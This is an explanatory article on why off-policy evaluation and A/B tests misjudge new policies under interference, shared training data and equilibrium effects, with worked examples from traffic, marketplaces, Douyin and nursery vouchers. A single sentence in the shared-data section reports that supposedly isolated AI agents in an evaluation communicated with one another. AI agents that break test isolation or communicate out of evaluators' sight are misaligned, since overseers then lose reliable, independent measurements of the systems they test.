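# Interference and performative effects: why logged outcomes can misjudge a new policy

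## What a log of past decisions can and cannot estimate

Off-policy evaluation is a family of statistical methods for estimating how a new decision rule would perform, using only records of decisions that an older rule made. Websites use it to compare ways of choosing advertisements, and medical researchers use it to compare ways of choosing treatments, because testing every candidate on real people is slow, expensive and sometimes unethical. The methods assume that a decision in one case does not affect other cases, and that the conditions that produced the records will stay the same under the new rule. A new rule can break both assumptions. Its decisions in some cases may change the outcomes of others, which statisticians call interference, and people, prices and institutions may respond to the rule itself, which machine-learning researchers call a performative effect. Either effect can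 make an estimate badly wrong even when every calculation is correct.

In this literature, a policy is any rule for choosing an action based on what the decision-maker knows about a case. A doctor's habit of giving one drug to older patients and another to younger ones is a policy, and so is a program that picks the advertisement at the top of a web page. The logging policy is the one in use when the records were collected. The target policy is the new one being evaluated, and its value is the average outcome per case, such as clicks per page or minutes per journey. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) uses a streaming service's home page as an example. The context is the user and the circumstances of the visit, the action is the playlist or podcast in the prominent slot, and the outcome is whether the user plays it. Before deploying a new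 recommender, the service wants to know from its existing records whether the new one would do better than the current one.

Each record shows only one action and its outcome. If the old recommender offered a podcast, nobody knows whether the same user would have played the album that the new one prefers. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) describes two standard ways to estimate how a new policy would perform despite these missing outcomes. The first is to fit a model that predicts outcomes from contexts and actions, then use it to predict the outcomes of the new policy's choices. The result is only as good as the model. The second, importance weighting, keeps the recorded outcomes but counts some more heavily than others, and it needs no model of outcomes.

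### Importance weighting, step by step

Suppose the old recommender offered podcasts to a random 10% of users and albums to the rest, and the new one would offer podcasts to 50%. Podcast records would be five times as common under the new policy as in the log, so each gets a weight of 5. Album records would fall from 90% to 50%, so each gets a weight of 5/9. The weighted average of the logged outcomes is the estimate for the new policy. A short derivation gives the general formula and shows where the two assumptions are used.

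Each case has a context x and an action a. The old policy chooses action a in context x with probability old(a | x), and the new policy chooses it with probability new(a | x). In general, a case's outcome could depend on its own context and on the actions taken in all the cases.

Step 1 (no interference) strikes everything off that list except the case's own action. Only then does it make sense to speak of m(x, a), the average outcome of action a in context x, without adding what happened to everybody else. The value of the new policy after deployment becomes:

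V(new) = average over x of [ sum over a of new(a | x) × m(x, a) ]

The contexts and the function m in that formula belong to the world after deployment, and the log comes from the world before it.

Step 2 replaces the contexts and m after deployment with those from the log. This step assumes stationarity, which means that the process turning actions into outcomes is the same after deployment as in the log.

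The remainder is algebra. Multiplying and dividing by old(a | x) leaves the inner sum unchanged:

sum over a of new(a | x) × m(x, a) = sum over a of old(a | x) × [ new(a | x) / old(a | x) ] × m(x, a)

The right-hand side is an average over actions drawn from the old policy, and the actions in the log came about in just that way. The analyst can therefore estimate it from the n records, writing r for a record's outcome and w for the ratio new(a | x) / old(a | x):

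estimate = (1/n) × sum over all records of w × r

The estimator also needs recorded action probabilities, so that the denominators are right, and overlap, meaning that the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new one might take. The estimate can still be wrong when both conditions hold, because neither bears on Steps 1 and 2.

Statisticians usually state Step 1 as part of the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA), which Donald Rubin named. His 1986 definition, quoted in NHS England's *Common Assumptions in Causal Inference Methodology*, requires a unit's outcome under a given treatment to be the same no matter how the treatment was assigned or what treatments other units receive. This means that there is no interference between units and that each action has only one version.

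Papers on off-policy evaluation tend to cover these assumptions in a line or two. Spear, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits*, assume "no hidden confounding, consistency and positivity" (positivity is another word for overlap). Dudík and colleagues assume that the distribution of rewards for each context and action does not change over time. Douglas and colleagues give more detail. They take consistency to mean that the outcome in a given context depends only on the action assigned there. They call this reasonable for a home page with a single slot and no interaction between users, but add that it may fail on social platforms with network effects.

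In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) studied the system that places advertisements on the search engine Bing. They rely on what they call an isolation assumption, by analogy with isolated systems in thermodynamics. It requires that the outcome of one trial not affect any other trial, and that the outside conditions of every trial come from one fixed distribution. They acknowledge that the assumption is "only true up to a point" and ask designers to track extra measurements that would show it breaking down, such as human ratings of how relevant the advertisements are.

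### The route example

A navigation service directs all the drivers between two towns. The main road always takes 30 minutes. The side road takes 10 + 20x minutes, where x is the share of drivers on it, so it slows as it fills. One morning the service directs 1,000 drivers and sends 100 of them, chosen at random, down the side road. Since x is 0.1, each of those 100 trips takes 12 minutes, and the average over all 1,000 trips is 28.2 minutes.

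If the target policy is "send everyone to the side road", the 900 main-road trips get a weight of 0/0.9 = 0 and the 100 side-road trips get a weight of 1/0.1 = 10. The estimated average is 100 × 10 × 12 / 1,000 = 12 minutes, so the change appears to save the average driver 16.2 minutes. But when the service makes the change, x rises to 1 and every journey takes 30 minutes, 1.8 minutes longer than the average on the morning of the log.

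The best policy sends half the drivers to the side road. If a share x of drivers takes that road, the average journey is 30(1 − x) + x(10 + 20x), or 30 − 20x + 20x² minutes. This is lowest at x = 0.5, where the side road takes 20 minutes and the average is 25. The estimator puts the average for this split at 21 minutes, which is 4 minutes too low. More seriously, it ranks the split well behind sending everyone to the side road, which is actually worse, so the error does not cancel out when the two policies are compared.

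The log has no hidden confounding, because the service randomised properly with known probabilities and each driver had a chance of being assigned either road. Even so, closer study of the log would not have revealed the effect of congestion. The share of drivers on the side road never varied, and every side-road trip took 12 minutes, as it would if congestion did not exist. *On the Foundations of the Design-Based Approach* (2025) illustrates the general problem with a two-person experiment that never treats both people at once. Interference that occurs only when both are treated cannot appear in the data, so the data cannot distinguish SUTVA from a weaker assumption that covers only the assignments the experiment could have produced.

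If any driver's action may affect any other driver's outcome, the estimator has to give up Step 1 and weight by the whole list of actions, using the ratio of the entire assignment's probabilities under the two policies. Loomba and Eckles (2026), in *Off-policy causal estimation in networks*, show that this weighted average is unbiased, meaning right on average over many repetitions, but that its variance generally grows exponentially with the number of units whose actions matter. Suppose each driver had gone to the side road on an independent one-in-ten draw. By their formula, the variance of the weight is 9 for a single driver and 10^1000 − 1 for all 1,000 drivers together. The log would have to contain a morning on which every draw favoured the side road, so overlap for each driver does not make the estimate usable for the traffic as a whole. Estimation becomes practical again only with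 some restriction on who can affect whom, such as the limits to known clusters in *Individualized Policy Evaluation and Learning under Clustered Network Interference* (2023).

### The deployment shift

Let V(a, b) stand for the value of policy a in the world produced by deploying policy b. The average of the raw log is V(old, old), which is 28.2 minutes in the route example. The importance-weighted estimate targets V(new, old): the journey time of one driver who follows the new policy while the rest of the traffic stays as it was, which is 12 minutes. What the service needs before it switches is V(new, new), and that is 30. The quantities are linked by an identity:

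V(new, new) = V(new, old) + [V(new, new) − V(new, old)]

The bracketed term is the deployment shift, which is the new policy's value in the world its own deployment produces minus its value in the world of the log. Here the shift is 18 minutes of driving. It is positive, so drives under the new policy would take longer than the log implies. A shift can also be favorable. For example, a treatment that cures patients quickly may free hospital beds for others, in which case the log understates the treatment's benefit to the hospital.

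More data of the same kind helps estimate only the first term. Suppose traffic lights scatter the journey times, with a standard deviation of 3 minutes. A log of 1,000 trips, with 10% on the side road, gives the 12-minute figure with a standard error of 0.3 minutes. A million trips, gathered over a thousand mornings with the same 10% on the side road, reduce the standard error to about 0.01 minutes. The confidence interval becomes much narrower, but it is still centered near 12 minutes instead of 30.

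Better methods can estimate V(new, old) more accurately, but they still estimate only that quantity. The doubly robust estimator that Dudík and colleagues study combines a model of outcomes with importance weights, and it is unbiased if either the model or the probabilities used in the weights are right. In a simulation by Douglas and colleagues with 10,000 possible actions, 1,000 records from a well-chosen logging policy gave an estimate as accurate as 100,000 records from a uniformly random one. Gains of that size matter to a firm with a limited budget for experiments.

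In *Performative Power*, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) state the identity in terms of losses. They consider a firm that deploys a predictive model and suffers a loss when the predictions miss. They use a distribution map, a function from each model to the data that results from deploying it. A new model's loss on the data it brings about equals its loss on the data an earlier model brought about, plus the difference between those two losses. Hardt and colleagues rightly call this a "tautology". It holds for any pair of models and does not give the size of the second term. They use it to separate two ways a firm can improve its results. The firm can learn, by fitting a model to data it already has, which lowers the first term, or it can steer, by choosing a model that moves people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. They add that the distinction also applies to objectives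 other than predictive accuracy.

The identity also helps in interpreting validation studies, such as the Bing work. Bottou and colleagues randomised the reserves, the minimum scores an advertisement needs to appear in the prominent positions above the search results. They multiplied the reserves by a random factor, between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases, and collected 22 million result pages over five weeks. They then reweighted the pages to estimate how many advertisements and clicks and how much revenue each page would have produced at other reserve levels. The estimates closely matched the results from a second slice of traffic of equal size, which ran over the same weeks with reserves about 18% lower.

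This is strong evidence that importance weighting recovers V(new, old), but hardly evidence about V(new, new), because the slice with lower reserves ran in a world still adapted to the old ones. The team deliberately assigned page views to slices without regard to the user, to suit the isolation assumption. No user therefore experienced the lower reserves consistently for five weeks, and advertisers were bidding for Bing's traffic as a whole. Bottou and colleagues explicitly ask how the system would have performed with different reserves "without incurring user or advertiser reactions", but a permanent cut across the whole search engine would cause such reactions.

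An ordinary live experiment on a small share of traffic has much the same limitation. It measures the new policy's results instead of calculating them from the log, but while the share is small, the old policy still largely shapes the conditions under which the new one is tested. Users are easy to split into treatment and control groups, but advertisers are harder to split because every auction involves several of them. Bottou and colleagues think that controlling for both at once is probably impossible.

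### Four routes to a shift

The shift can arise through other units. *A Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Off-Policy Evaluation in Two-sided Markets* (2022) gives the example of a ride-hailing company that subsidises drivers in one part of a city. The subsidy attracts drivers from neighbouring areas, so an area's outcomes also depend on subsidies in nearby areas. An estimate that considers each area's data in isolation is therefore biased.

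Prices and capacity produce a shift even when cases have no direct contact, because all the cases draw on a common pool. The side road is one such pool, and a hospital's resources are another. *Ten Rules for Conducting Retrospective Pharmacoepidemiological Analyses* describes a trial patient whose recovery frees resources for an untreated patient in the next room. In an advertising auction, prices connect the cases. Advertisers set their bids by the clicks they get and what they pay for them, so they bid differently when the engine changes how it scores advertisements. The new bids then move auction prices away from those logged under the old bids.

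People may also adapt to the policy itself. Hardt and colleagues note that video creators adjust the length, type and description of their videos to suit a platform's ranking model, so they may adjust them again when the model changes. Officials who use a system can adapt to it too. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models judges who receive algorithmic predictions in some of their cases and whose responsiveness to the predictions changes with exposure. Under that model, the outcome of one person's case can depend on how many of the judge's other cases came with predictions, which violates SUTVA even though the people in those cases never meet.

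Finally, a policy's actions can change its environment in lasting ways that affect every later decision. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) calls this active non-stationarity, to distinguish it from passive non-stationarity, which has outside causes. Its toy example is a robot that does a daily task either by walking, for a reward of 8, or by running, for a reward of 10. Running wears out the motors and lowers the next day's reward for both gaits by a small factor. Running therefore earns more than walking on any single day but less over a long enough period. A log from a period when the robot mostly walked would show a reward of close to 10 a day for running, but that figure holds only while the robot seldom runs.

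## When one unit's treatment changes another unit's outcome

Suppose an online marketplace gives some of its sellers a new listing format. The format's effect on a seller's sales depends on how many of her competitors also have it, so no single number describes that effect. Standard causal notation leaves out this dependence because it defines only two potential outcomes for each seller: her sales with the format and her sales without it.

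To account for competitors, we number the sellers from 1 to n and write z_i = 1 if seller i has the format and z_i = 0 if she does not. The full list z = (z_1, ..., z_n) is the assignment, and seller i's sales, Y_i(z), are a function of the whole list. With 100 sellers there are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible lists, and in an experiment we observe her sales under only one of them. SUTVA assumes that her sales are the same under all lists with the same z_i, so she has only two potential outcomes.

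The "effect of the format" now has two meanings. The direct effect on seller i is the change in her sales when she gets the format and everybody else's assignment stays as it is. The total effect compares giving the format to everyone with giving it to no one:

total effect = average over i of [ Y_i(everyone) − Y_i(no one) ]

A marketplace that is deciding whether to launch the format needs the total effect. To see how the two are related, add and subtract Y_i(only i), the sales of seller i when she alone has the format:

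Y_i(everyone) − Y_i(no one) = [ Y_i(only i) − Y_i(no one) ] + [ Y_i(everyone) − Y_i(only i) ]

The first bracket is the direct effect when no competitor has the format. The second is the spillover onto seller i when all her competitors get it too. Under SUTVA the spillover is zero, so the direct and total effects are equal.

### A marketplace with 100 buyers

Suppose 100 buyers each buy one item from one of 100 sellers. The sellers start out equally attractive, so each can expect one sale on average. For each purchase, a seller with the new format is twice as likely to be chosen as a seller without it.

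The marketplace gives the format to 50 sellers at random, so there are now 150 tickets for each of the 100 purchases. A seller with the format expects 100 × 2/150 = 1.33 sales and a seller without it expects 0.67, so the format appears to raise sales by 100%. But the sellers with the format are taking their extra sales from the others. When the marketplace launches the format for everyone, there are 200 tickets, each seller holds two, and each expects one sale, the same as before the format existed, so the total effect is zero.

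Importance weighting has the same problem. To estimate the value of "give everyone the format", it assigns a weight of 2 to the 50 sellers who had it and 0 to the rest, which gives 50 × 2 × 1.33/100 = 1.33 sales per seller. That would be 133 sales, which is impossible with 100 buyers who buy one item each. The operators of a real marketplace could miss the error because they do not know in advance how many purchases a launch would produce.

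A smaller experiment would not help. If a share p of the sellers has the format, those with it expect 2/(1 + p) sales and those without it expect 1/(1 + p), so the apparent gain is 100% at every p. The first seller to get the format goes from 1 expected sale to 1.98, and the last goes from 0.50 to 1. Each seller sells more by adopting the format, whatever the others do, but when all of them adopt it, each expects 1 sale, as before. In terms of the two brackets, the direct effect of 0.98 and the spillover of −0.98 cancel.

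The comparison would also give the same result in a market where the format increases total sales. Suppose each buyer can also leave without a purchase, and that option holds 100 tickets. When no seller uses the format, half the buyers purchase something and each seller expects 0.5 sales. When every seller uses it, sellers hold 200 of the 300 tickets and expect 0.67 sales each, so the total effect is a 33% gain. In an experiment on half the sellers, those with the format expect 0.8 sales and those without it expect 0.4, so the apparent gain is again 100%.

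### Weighting whole assignments

Loomba and Eckles's result on weighting by the entire assignment also applies here. If 20 units each have an independent one-half chance of treatment and we want to estimate the average outcome under full treatment, the assignment that treats all 20 gets a weight of 2^20 = 1,048,576 and every other assignment gets a weight of zero. If the true average is 1, the estimate is zero in nearly every experiment and about a million in about one experiment in a million.

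Such weights don't work for the marketplace experiment, because it always gives the format to exactly 50 sellers and so never to every seller.

### Exposure mappings

An exposure mapping is a function that reduces the full assignment to a short description of what affects a given unit, such as "treated, with three treated neighbours". Two assignments with the same description must give the unit the same expected outcome. The analyst then needs the probability of each description, which is usually far higher than the probability of any complete assignment.

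*Experimentation Under Non-stationary Interference* (Jia, Frazier and colleagues, 2025) uses a strict version. It keeps a unit's outcome only if the unit and all its neighbours had the same treatment over a recent stretch of time, and it divides that outcome by the probability of such uniform exposure. If a fair coin flip decides whether each unit is treated in a single period, a unit and its four neighbours are all treated with probability 1/32, so the unit's outcome gets a weight of 32, regardless of the size of the network.

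A looser mapping lowers the weight further. If a unit counts as fully exposed when it and at least three of its four neighbours get the treatment, the probability of full exposure rises to 5/32 and the weight falls to 6.4. But the estimate is biased if the fourth neighbour's treatment affects the unit's outcome. The simulations in *Clustered Switchback Designs for Experimentation Under Spatio-temporal Interference* (Jia, Kallus and Yu, 2023) use a rule of this kind, with an adjustable tolerance for neighbours who got the other treatment.

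In the marketplace, the right mapping is easy to write down, since a seller's sales depend on her own format and on the share of sellers who have it. But the experiment can't be used to estimate the effect of that share, because the share was always one half. Estimating it would require results from several separate markets, or several periods, with different shares.

The mapping also has to remain valid throughout the experiment. In their 2025 paper, Jia and colleagues allow the network to change, as when drivers move around a city, but assume that it changes independently of the treatments. A subsidy meant to draw drivers into a district would violate this assumption, because the treatment would change who competes with whom.

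### Clusters and time blocks

Experimenters can also make full exposure more common by changing how they randomise. In a cluster design, they divide the units into groups that interact little with one another and give every member of a group the same treatment. If a unit and its four neighbours are in one cluster, a single coin flip decides the treatment of all five, and the weight falls from 32 to 2. Each additional cluster doubles the weight, so it is 8 if the unit and its neighbours span three clusters.

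Randomising by cluster reduces the number of independent assignments. An experiment on 1,000 sellers in 20 towns, randomised by town, has only 20. If sellers in the same town have nearly identical results, its standard error is about seven times that of an experiment with 1,000 independent sellers. Larger clusters contain more of the spillovers but leave fewer independent assignments.

A switchback design randomly assigns policies to blocks of time instead, with the whole market under one policy in each block. While the new format is on, every seller has it, so no seller competes against one with the old format. The design assumes that the effects of one block fade before they distort the next. But a shopper may see a recommendation under the old algorithm and buy after the switch, which makes it unclear which algorithm led to the purchase. Blocks of a few hours are also too short to capture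 price changes that sellers would take weeks to make.

The two papers led by Jia describe this fading with a mixing time, t_mix. If two copies of the same unit start in different conditions but receive the same treatments, the difference between them must shrink each period to at most e^(−1/t_mix) times its previous size. The analyst uses only outcomes that follow r periods of uniform treatment. For outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1, Jia and colleagues prove in the 2025 paper that the remaining bias is at most e^(−r/t_mix). With a mixing time of one hour, a three-hour wait reduces that limit to about 0.05. Experimenters can't observe the mixing time directly, so the guarantee depends on how accurately they guess how long effects last.

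When the whole market switches together, adding sellers or drivers does not improve the error bound. In the 2023 paper, Jia and colleagues bound the mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth, by a quantity that grows with t_mix/T, where T is the number of periods, and does not depend on the number of units. If clusters of units are randomised separately in each time block, the bound shrinks as units are added. DoorDash, an American delivery company, randomises promotions this way, with a separate draw for each region and hour. For N units on a grid that affect others up to a distance h, the bound becomes proportional to t_mix × h²/(T × N), apart from logarithmic factors. If spillovers reach twice as far, an experiment needs four times as many units or periods for the same bound.

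### Randomising buyers and sellers

In a two-sided market, the platform can randomise buyers instead of sellers. Suppose the marketplace shows half its buyers the new format on every listing and the other half the old one. Both groups still buy one item each, so the experiment correctly finds no effect on purchases. The comparison is unbiased because any number of buyers can choose the same seller. If each seller had a single item, such as a flat for one week, buyers who saw the new format could take listings that other buyers would have booked, and the comparison between buyers would be biased too.

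In two-sided randomisation the platform draws both groups at random and shows the new format only when a selected buyer looks at a selected seller. With half of each side selected, the expected sales per seller are:

| | From the 50 selected buyers | From the 50 other buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Selected seller | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Other seller | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The right-hand column shows sales without the format. Compared with it, a selected seller gains 0.17 sales among the selected buyers and an unselected seller loses 0.17. The gains and losses cancel, so we can see that sales moved from unselected sellers to selected ones, which we could not see in a seller-side experiment.

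This reading requires that unselected buyers behave as they would without the experiment, which again fails if stock can run out. Only a quarter of the buyer-seller pairs get the new format, so the estimates are noisier than they would be with half the pairs. Predicting sales when every seller has the format still requires a model of how buyers choose. The platform must also be able to control the format separately for each pair.

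### A city as eight agents

Often the records already exist, so an experimenter can't choose clusters or time blocks. *A Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Off-Policy Evaluation in Two-sided Markets* addresses this case for a ride-hailing company that decides which regions to offer subsidies in. The paper divides a city into eight regions and treats each as an agent, a decision-maker in a shared environment. Each region's state includes the number of ride requests, the number of available drivers and a measure of the mismatch between the two. A region's potential outcome depends on current and past subsidies in all eight regions.

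Each of the eight regions either has a subsidy or does not, so there are 2^8 = 256 combinations at any one moment, and the amount of data needed for a reliable estimate grows exponentially with the number of regions. The paper proposes a mean-field approximation, which replaces the separate influences of many agents with their average. If only the number of other regions with a subsidy matters, a region faces 2 × 8 = 16 combinations instead of 256. The approximation is wrong when it matters which regions have the subsidy, as it would if drivers came mainly from the district next door. The paper includes a statistical test for such failures.

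The estimator is doubly robust. It combines a prediction of each region's long-run reward with a ratio that measures how much more often a situation arises under the target policy than under the logging policy. The estimator accounts for interference between regions and the movement of drivers over time, but it still assumes a form of stationarity. If drivers learned to wait for subsidies before starting work, the old records would no longer describe how they respond.

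### Airbnb and eBay

The size of the error in real markets is hard to measure, because a company that runs an experiment seldom learns the true total effect. To address this, Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, randomly divided Airbnb listings between two tests of the same increase in the platform's fees. One test randomised individual listings, while the other randomised clusters of similar listings, which the team had built from earlier observational data. Since the fee change was the same, a difference between the two estimates beyond chance would be a sign of interference.

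They found that at least 20% of the effect estimated by the individual-level test was interference bias, which cluster randomisation removed. When fees rise on some listings, guests can instead book similar listings whose fees have not risen. The individual-level comparison counts such a booking twice, as a loss to the first listing and a gain to the second. If the test had shown a gap of 10 bookings, at least 2 would have been due to this bias.

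The 20% is a lower bound because guests can also switch to listings in other clusters, which probably leaves some bias in the clustered estimate. Holtz and colleagues also found signs that the bias was worse where demand was scarce relative to supply, but the difference was not statistically significant. This pattern fits the marketplace example, in which sellers compete for a fixed number of buyers. The main result is direct field evidence, but it covers one kind of intervention on one platform.

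Blake and Coey's earlier study of eBay, *Why Marketplace Experimentation Is Harder than It Seems* (2014), pointed out the same problem. Farias, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Correcting for Interference in Experiments*, cite it and earlier work on Airbnb for the claim that the bias can be as large as the effect. If a bias that large had the same sign as the effect, an experimenter who ignored interference would report twice the true effect.

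### The correction tested at Douyin

Farias and colleagues faced a case in which most of the designs above were unavailable. Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, wanted to know whether high-definition (HD) livestreams would increase the time viewers spend on the app. HD is a feature for creators, so the company could randomise which creators had it but could not control which viewers saw it. Creators compete for the same viewers' time, so time spent on an HD stream may come from other creators' streams.

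A small example from their paper shows the problem. A viewer has 30 minutes. She would watch a standard video for 15 minutes and an HD video for 20, but she leaves when her 30 minutes are up, even in the middle of a video. HD therefore has no effect on her total time. In the experiment, each video is HD with probability one half, so she is equally likely to see any of four sequences.

The naive estimator adds up the minutes spent on HD videos, subtracts the minutes spent on standard ones and doubles the result, because each format appears half the time. The correction that Farias and colleagues propose credits each video with its own minutes and with all the minutes that follow it in the session. The two scores work out as follows:

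| Videos shown | Minutes watched | Naive score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HD, then HD | 20 + 10 | 60 | 80 |
| HD, then standard | 20 + 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Standard, then HD | 15 + 15 | 0 | −30 |
| Standard, then standard | 15 + 15 | −60 | −90 |
| Average | 30 | 5 | 0 |

The naive estimator gives a gain of 5 minutes when the true gain is zero. (The paper reports 2.5 minutes, but its formula yields 5.) The corrected score gives the right answer because it accounts for a longer first video leaving less time for the second.

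The correction, called differences-in-Qs, is not always exact. Let δ be the largest change that switching one video to HD can make to the probabilities of what the viewer does next. The naive estimate's bias and the effect itself are both of order δ, so they can be similar in size. The corrected estimate's bias is at most proportional to δ², so halving δ cuts this limit to a quarter. The method therefore suits small changes to a platform much better than large ones. It also requires that HD not alter which videos the recommendation system shows.

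Farias and colleagues tested the estimators in a simulation that they calibrated to Douyin's data on how long people watch and how many videos they see. In one case the true effect of HD was a fall of 1.89% in total viewing time. Streaming in HD drains batteries and data allowances faster, so a fall is plausible even if viewers stay longer with each video. With 100 million simulated viewers, or about a day's traffic, the results were:

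| Method | Average estimate (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Naive comparison | +9.43 | 0.22 |
| Importance weighting of whole sessions | −1.89 | 26.24 |
| Differences-in-Qs | −1.92 | 2.44 |
| Differences-in-Qs, doubly robust | −1.92 | 0.04 |

The naive comparison has the wrong sign and is about five times too large, and the company would be confident in it because its standard deviation is small. Weighting whole sessions gives the right answer on average, but a typical error is more than ten times the effect, which makes the method useless in practice. Adding a doubly robust step reduced its standard deviation only to about 21 points.

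The simpler of the two corrected versions is sensitive to small errors in the assumed chance of treatment. When the true chance was 50.1% instead of the assumed 50%, its average estimate moved from −1.92% to +2.70%. The doubly robust version's estimate barely changed. But for a true effect of −0.01%, the doubly robust version gave −0.05%, which is close in absolute terms but five times too large.

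These figures come from a simulated market in which the causes of interference are known and take the form the method was designed to handle. Farias and colleagues installed the estimator on Douyin's experimentation platform and say they also tried it in real experiments, but the published results do not compare its forecasts with what happened after a full launch. The figures are therefore good evidence that a naive estimate can have the wrong sign, but weaker evidence that the correction would have given Douyin the right number.

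### Interference through shared training data

Units can interfere even if they never meet, trade or compete, because the policies being compared may learn from each other's data. A recommendation system usually retrains on recent user behaviour. If a platform tests two such systems at once and stores all the results in one database, each system learns partly from how users responded to the other's recommendations.

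*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) describes a field experiment in which a large recommendation system showed treated users more recently published content. Users in the control group also began to consume more of it, although their algorithm had not changed. The control algorithm had learned from the training data that treated users generated about new content. The experimenters had randomised by country to limit direct influence between users.

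Jeunen (2023), in *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models*, considers such pooling widespread in the industry but gives no count. Pooling is easier to build than separate databases, and it gives every model more data. To show what can go wrong, Jeunen simulated several learning methods that chose among 11 items with click rates between 5% and 15%, over two million rounds. With pooled data, the methods that always chose the item with the best record so far did very well, and a method that picked items at random in a fixed fraction of rounds came last. When each method learned only from its own data, the random-picking method came second. Jeunen calls the example, which is meant to show that such a reversal is possible, overly simplified.

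Separating the data removes this source of interference, but a model that serves 1% of users would then learn from only 1% of the data, so its results could understate how well it would do after a full launch. Separation can also fail without the experimenters' knowledge. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that supposedly isolated AI agents in a test had communicated with one another, so their runs were not independent units.

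Li and colleagues therefore accept the sharing and ask when the experiment still identifies the better algorithm. They study bandit algorithms, which repeatedly choose among options of unknown quality and learn from the results. Such an algorithm must divide its choices between exploring options with little data and exploiting the one that looks best. Its regret is the total reward it loses by not choosing the best option every time.

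The simplest such algorithm is the greedy one, which always picks the option with the highest average so far. Suppose it recommends one of two cleaning companies to each customer. The better company satisfies 80% of customers and the worse one 20%. The algorithm tries each company once. With probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, the better company disappoints its first customer and the worse one pleases its first. The better company's average is then 0 and the other's stays above 0, so the algorithm never recommends the better company again. Each later customer has a 0.2 chance of being satisfied instead of 0.8, a loss of 0.6. Averaged over all possible results of the first two trials, the loss is at least 0.04 × 0.6 = 0.024 per customer, however long the algorithm runs.

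When the greedy algorithm runs alongside one that keeps trying both companies, and the two share their ratings, the second algorithm's trials soon correct the better company's average and the greedy algorithm returns to it. The greedy algorithm benefits from these trials, but they add only to the other algorithm's regret. Li and colleagues prove that under sharing the greedy algorithm's expected regret stays below a fixed constant, while the exploring algorithm's regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of users. The experiment therefore favours the greedy algorithm, even though it would do much worse than the other if each ran alone, because its regret would then grow in direct proportion to the number of users.

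Sharing data does not change the ranking when the worse algorithm does badly because it explores too much. Its losses come from unnecessary trials, which it still makes when it has access to another algorithm's data. For two standard families of exploring algorithms, Li and colleagues prove that the one that explores too much has higher regret with or without data sharing. In simulations with two options, sharing even made a single experiment more likely to rank the algorithms correctly for one of these families, apparently because both algorithms had the same good or bad luck.

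The proofs cover particular algorithms and assume that the options' quality never changes and that all users have the same tastes, so the rule is only a guide to what to suspect in a commercial system. Applying it also requires knowing why the weaker algorithm is weak, which a company usually does not know before the test. Li and colleagues suggest that companies launching gradually watch whether overall results get worse as the apparent winner receives more of the traffic. If they do, the winner may have been relying on the loser's exploration.

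## When prices and capacity adjust to the new policy

A policy can change the outcomes of people who have no contact with anyone it treats. If a government pays more students to attend college, graduates face more competition for graduate jobs, and the pay of people who graduated years earlier may fall. Economists call this an equilibrium effect. The policy changes supply or demand, and a price, wage or waiting time then changes for everyone in the market until supply and demand match again. Cluster designs offer little help when everyone trades in one market, because no group of buyers and sellers is separate from the rest.

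### How a voucher moves a price

Suppose a city has 1,000 families with young children. When nurseries charge p dollars a day, 1,000 − 10p families want a place and the nurseries offer 400 + 5p places. Supply equals demand at $40 a day, with 600 children in nurseries. The city is considering giving every family a voucher worth $12 a day.

At the old fee of $40, a family with a voucher would pay $28, so 720 families would want a place. The nurseries offer only 600 places at that fee, and the shortage lets them charge more. Each extra dollar deters 10 families and adds 5 places, so an $8 increase closes the shortage of 120. At $48, families pay $36 after the voucher and 640 children attend. The voucher adds 40 places, a third of the 120 extra places that families would want at the old fee.

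A trial with ten families would barely move the fee. It would show the share of families who want a place rising from 60% to 72%, so the voucher's value under the conditions in the log is 72%. After the launch the share is 64%, so the deployment shift is 64 − 72 = −8 percentage points.

A bigger trial gives the same wrong answer. If half the families get vouchers, the fee settles at $44. Of the 500 families with a voucher, 340 use a nursery (68%), compared with 280 of the 500 without one (56%). The gap is again 12 points because both groups face the same fee, so comparing them cancels out the fee's effect. Nursery use among families without vouchers has also fallen from 60% to 56%, although the city changed nothing for them directly.

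The size of the trial's error depends on how easily nurseries can add places. If they could add none, the fee would rise by the full $12 and attendance would not change. If they could add any number at $40 each, the fee would stay the same and the trial's estimate would be correct. The same city might be close to the first case in the month after the launch and closer to the second some years later, when new nurseries have opened.

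When the fee cannot rise, a queue forms instead. If $40 were the legal maximum, then 720 families would apply for 600 places, and an applicant's chance of getting one would fall from 100% to 83%. The voucher would then affect who gets a place but not how many children attend.

### Tuition subsidies and graduate wages

The best-known estimate of such an effect comes from a simulation by Heckman, Lochner and Taber in *General-Equilibrium Treatment Effects* (1998). In their model of the mid-1980s American economy, people choose whether to attend college, and wages depend on how many workers have each level of schooling. A $500 tuition subsidy, paid for by a proportional tax, raised college attendance by 5.3% when wages were held fixed but by only 0.46% when wages could adjust.

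In the model, about 45 in every 100 people attend college without the subsidy. The subsidy raises that number by 2.4 in the fixed-wage calculation, but by only about 0.2 in the full calculation. More graduates lower the wage advantage of a degree, and people who foresee this have less reason to enrol. An estimate that compares enrolment in places with different tuition fees misses this change in wages, because a local difference in fees hardly alters what graduates earn nationally.

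Since the $500 subsidy had so little effect, Heckman and colleagues used a $5,000 subsidy to see who gains and who loses. The table gives the change in the present value of a person's lifetime earnings, in 1995 dollars. The first column of changes keeps the old tax rate, the next adds the tax rise that pays for the subsidy, and the last adds the subsidy itself.

| Group | Share of people | Old tax rate | With the tax rise | With tax rise and subsidy |
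|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never attend college | 52.8% | +9,512 | −24 | −24 |
| Attend in both cases | 44.4% | −7,654 | −18,204 | +420 |
| Attend only with the subsidy | 2.5% | −4,231 | −13,446 | +1,529 |
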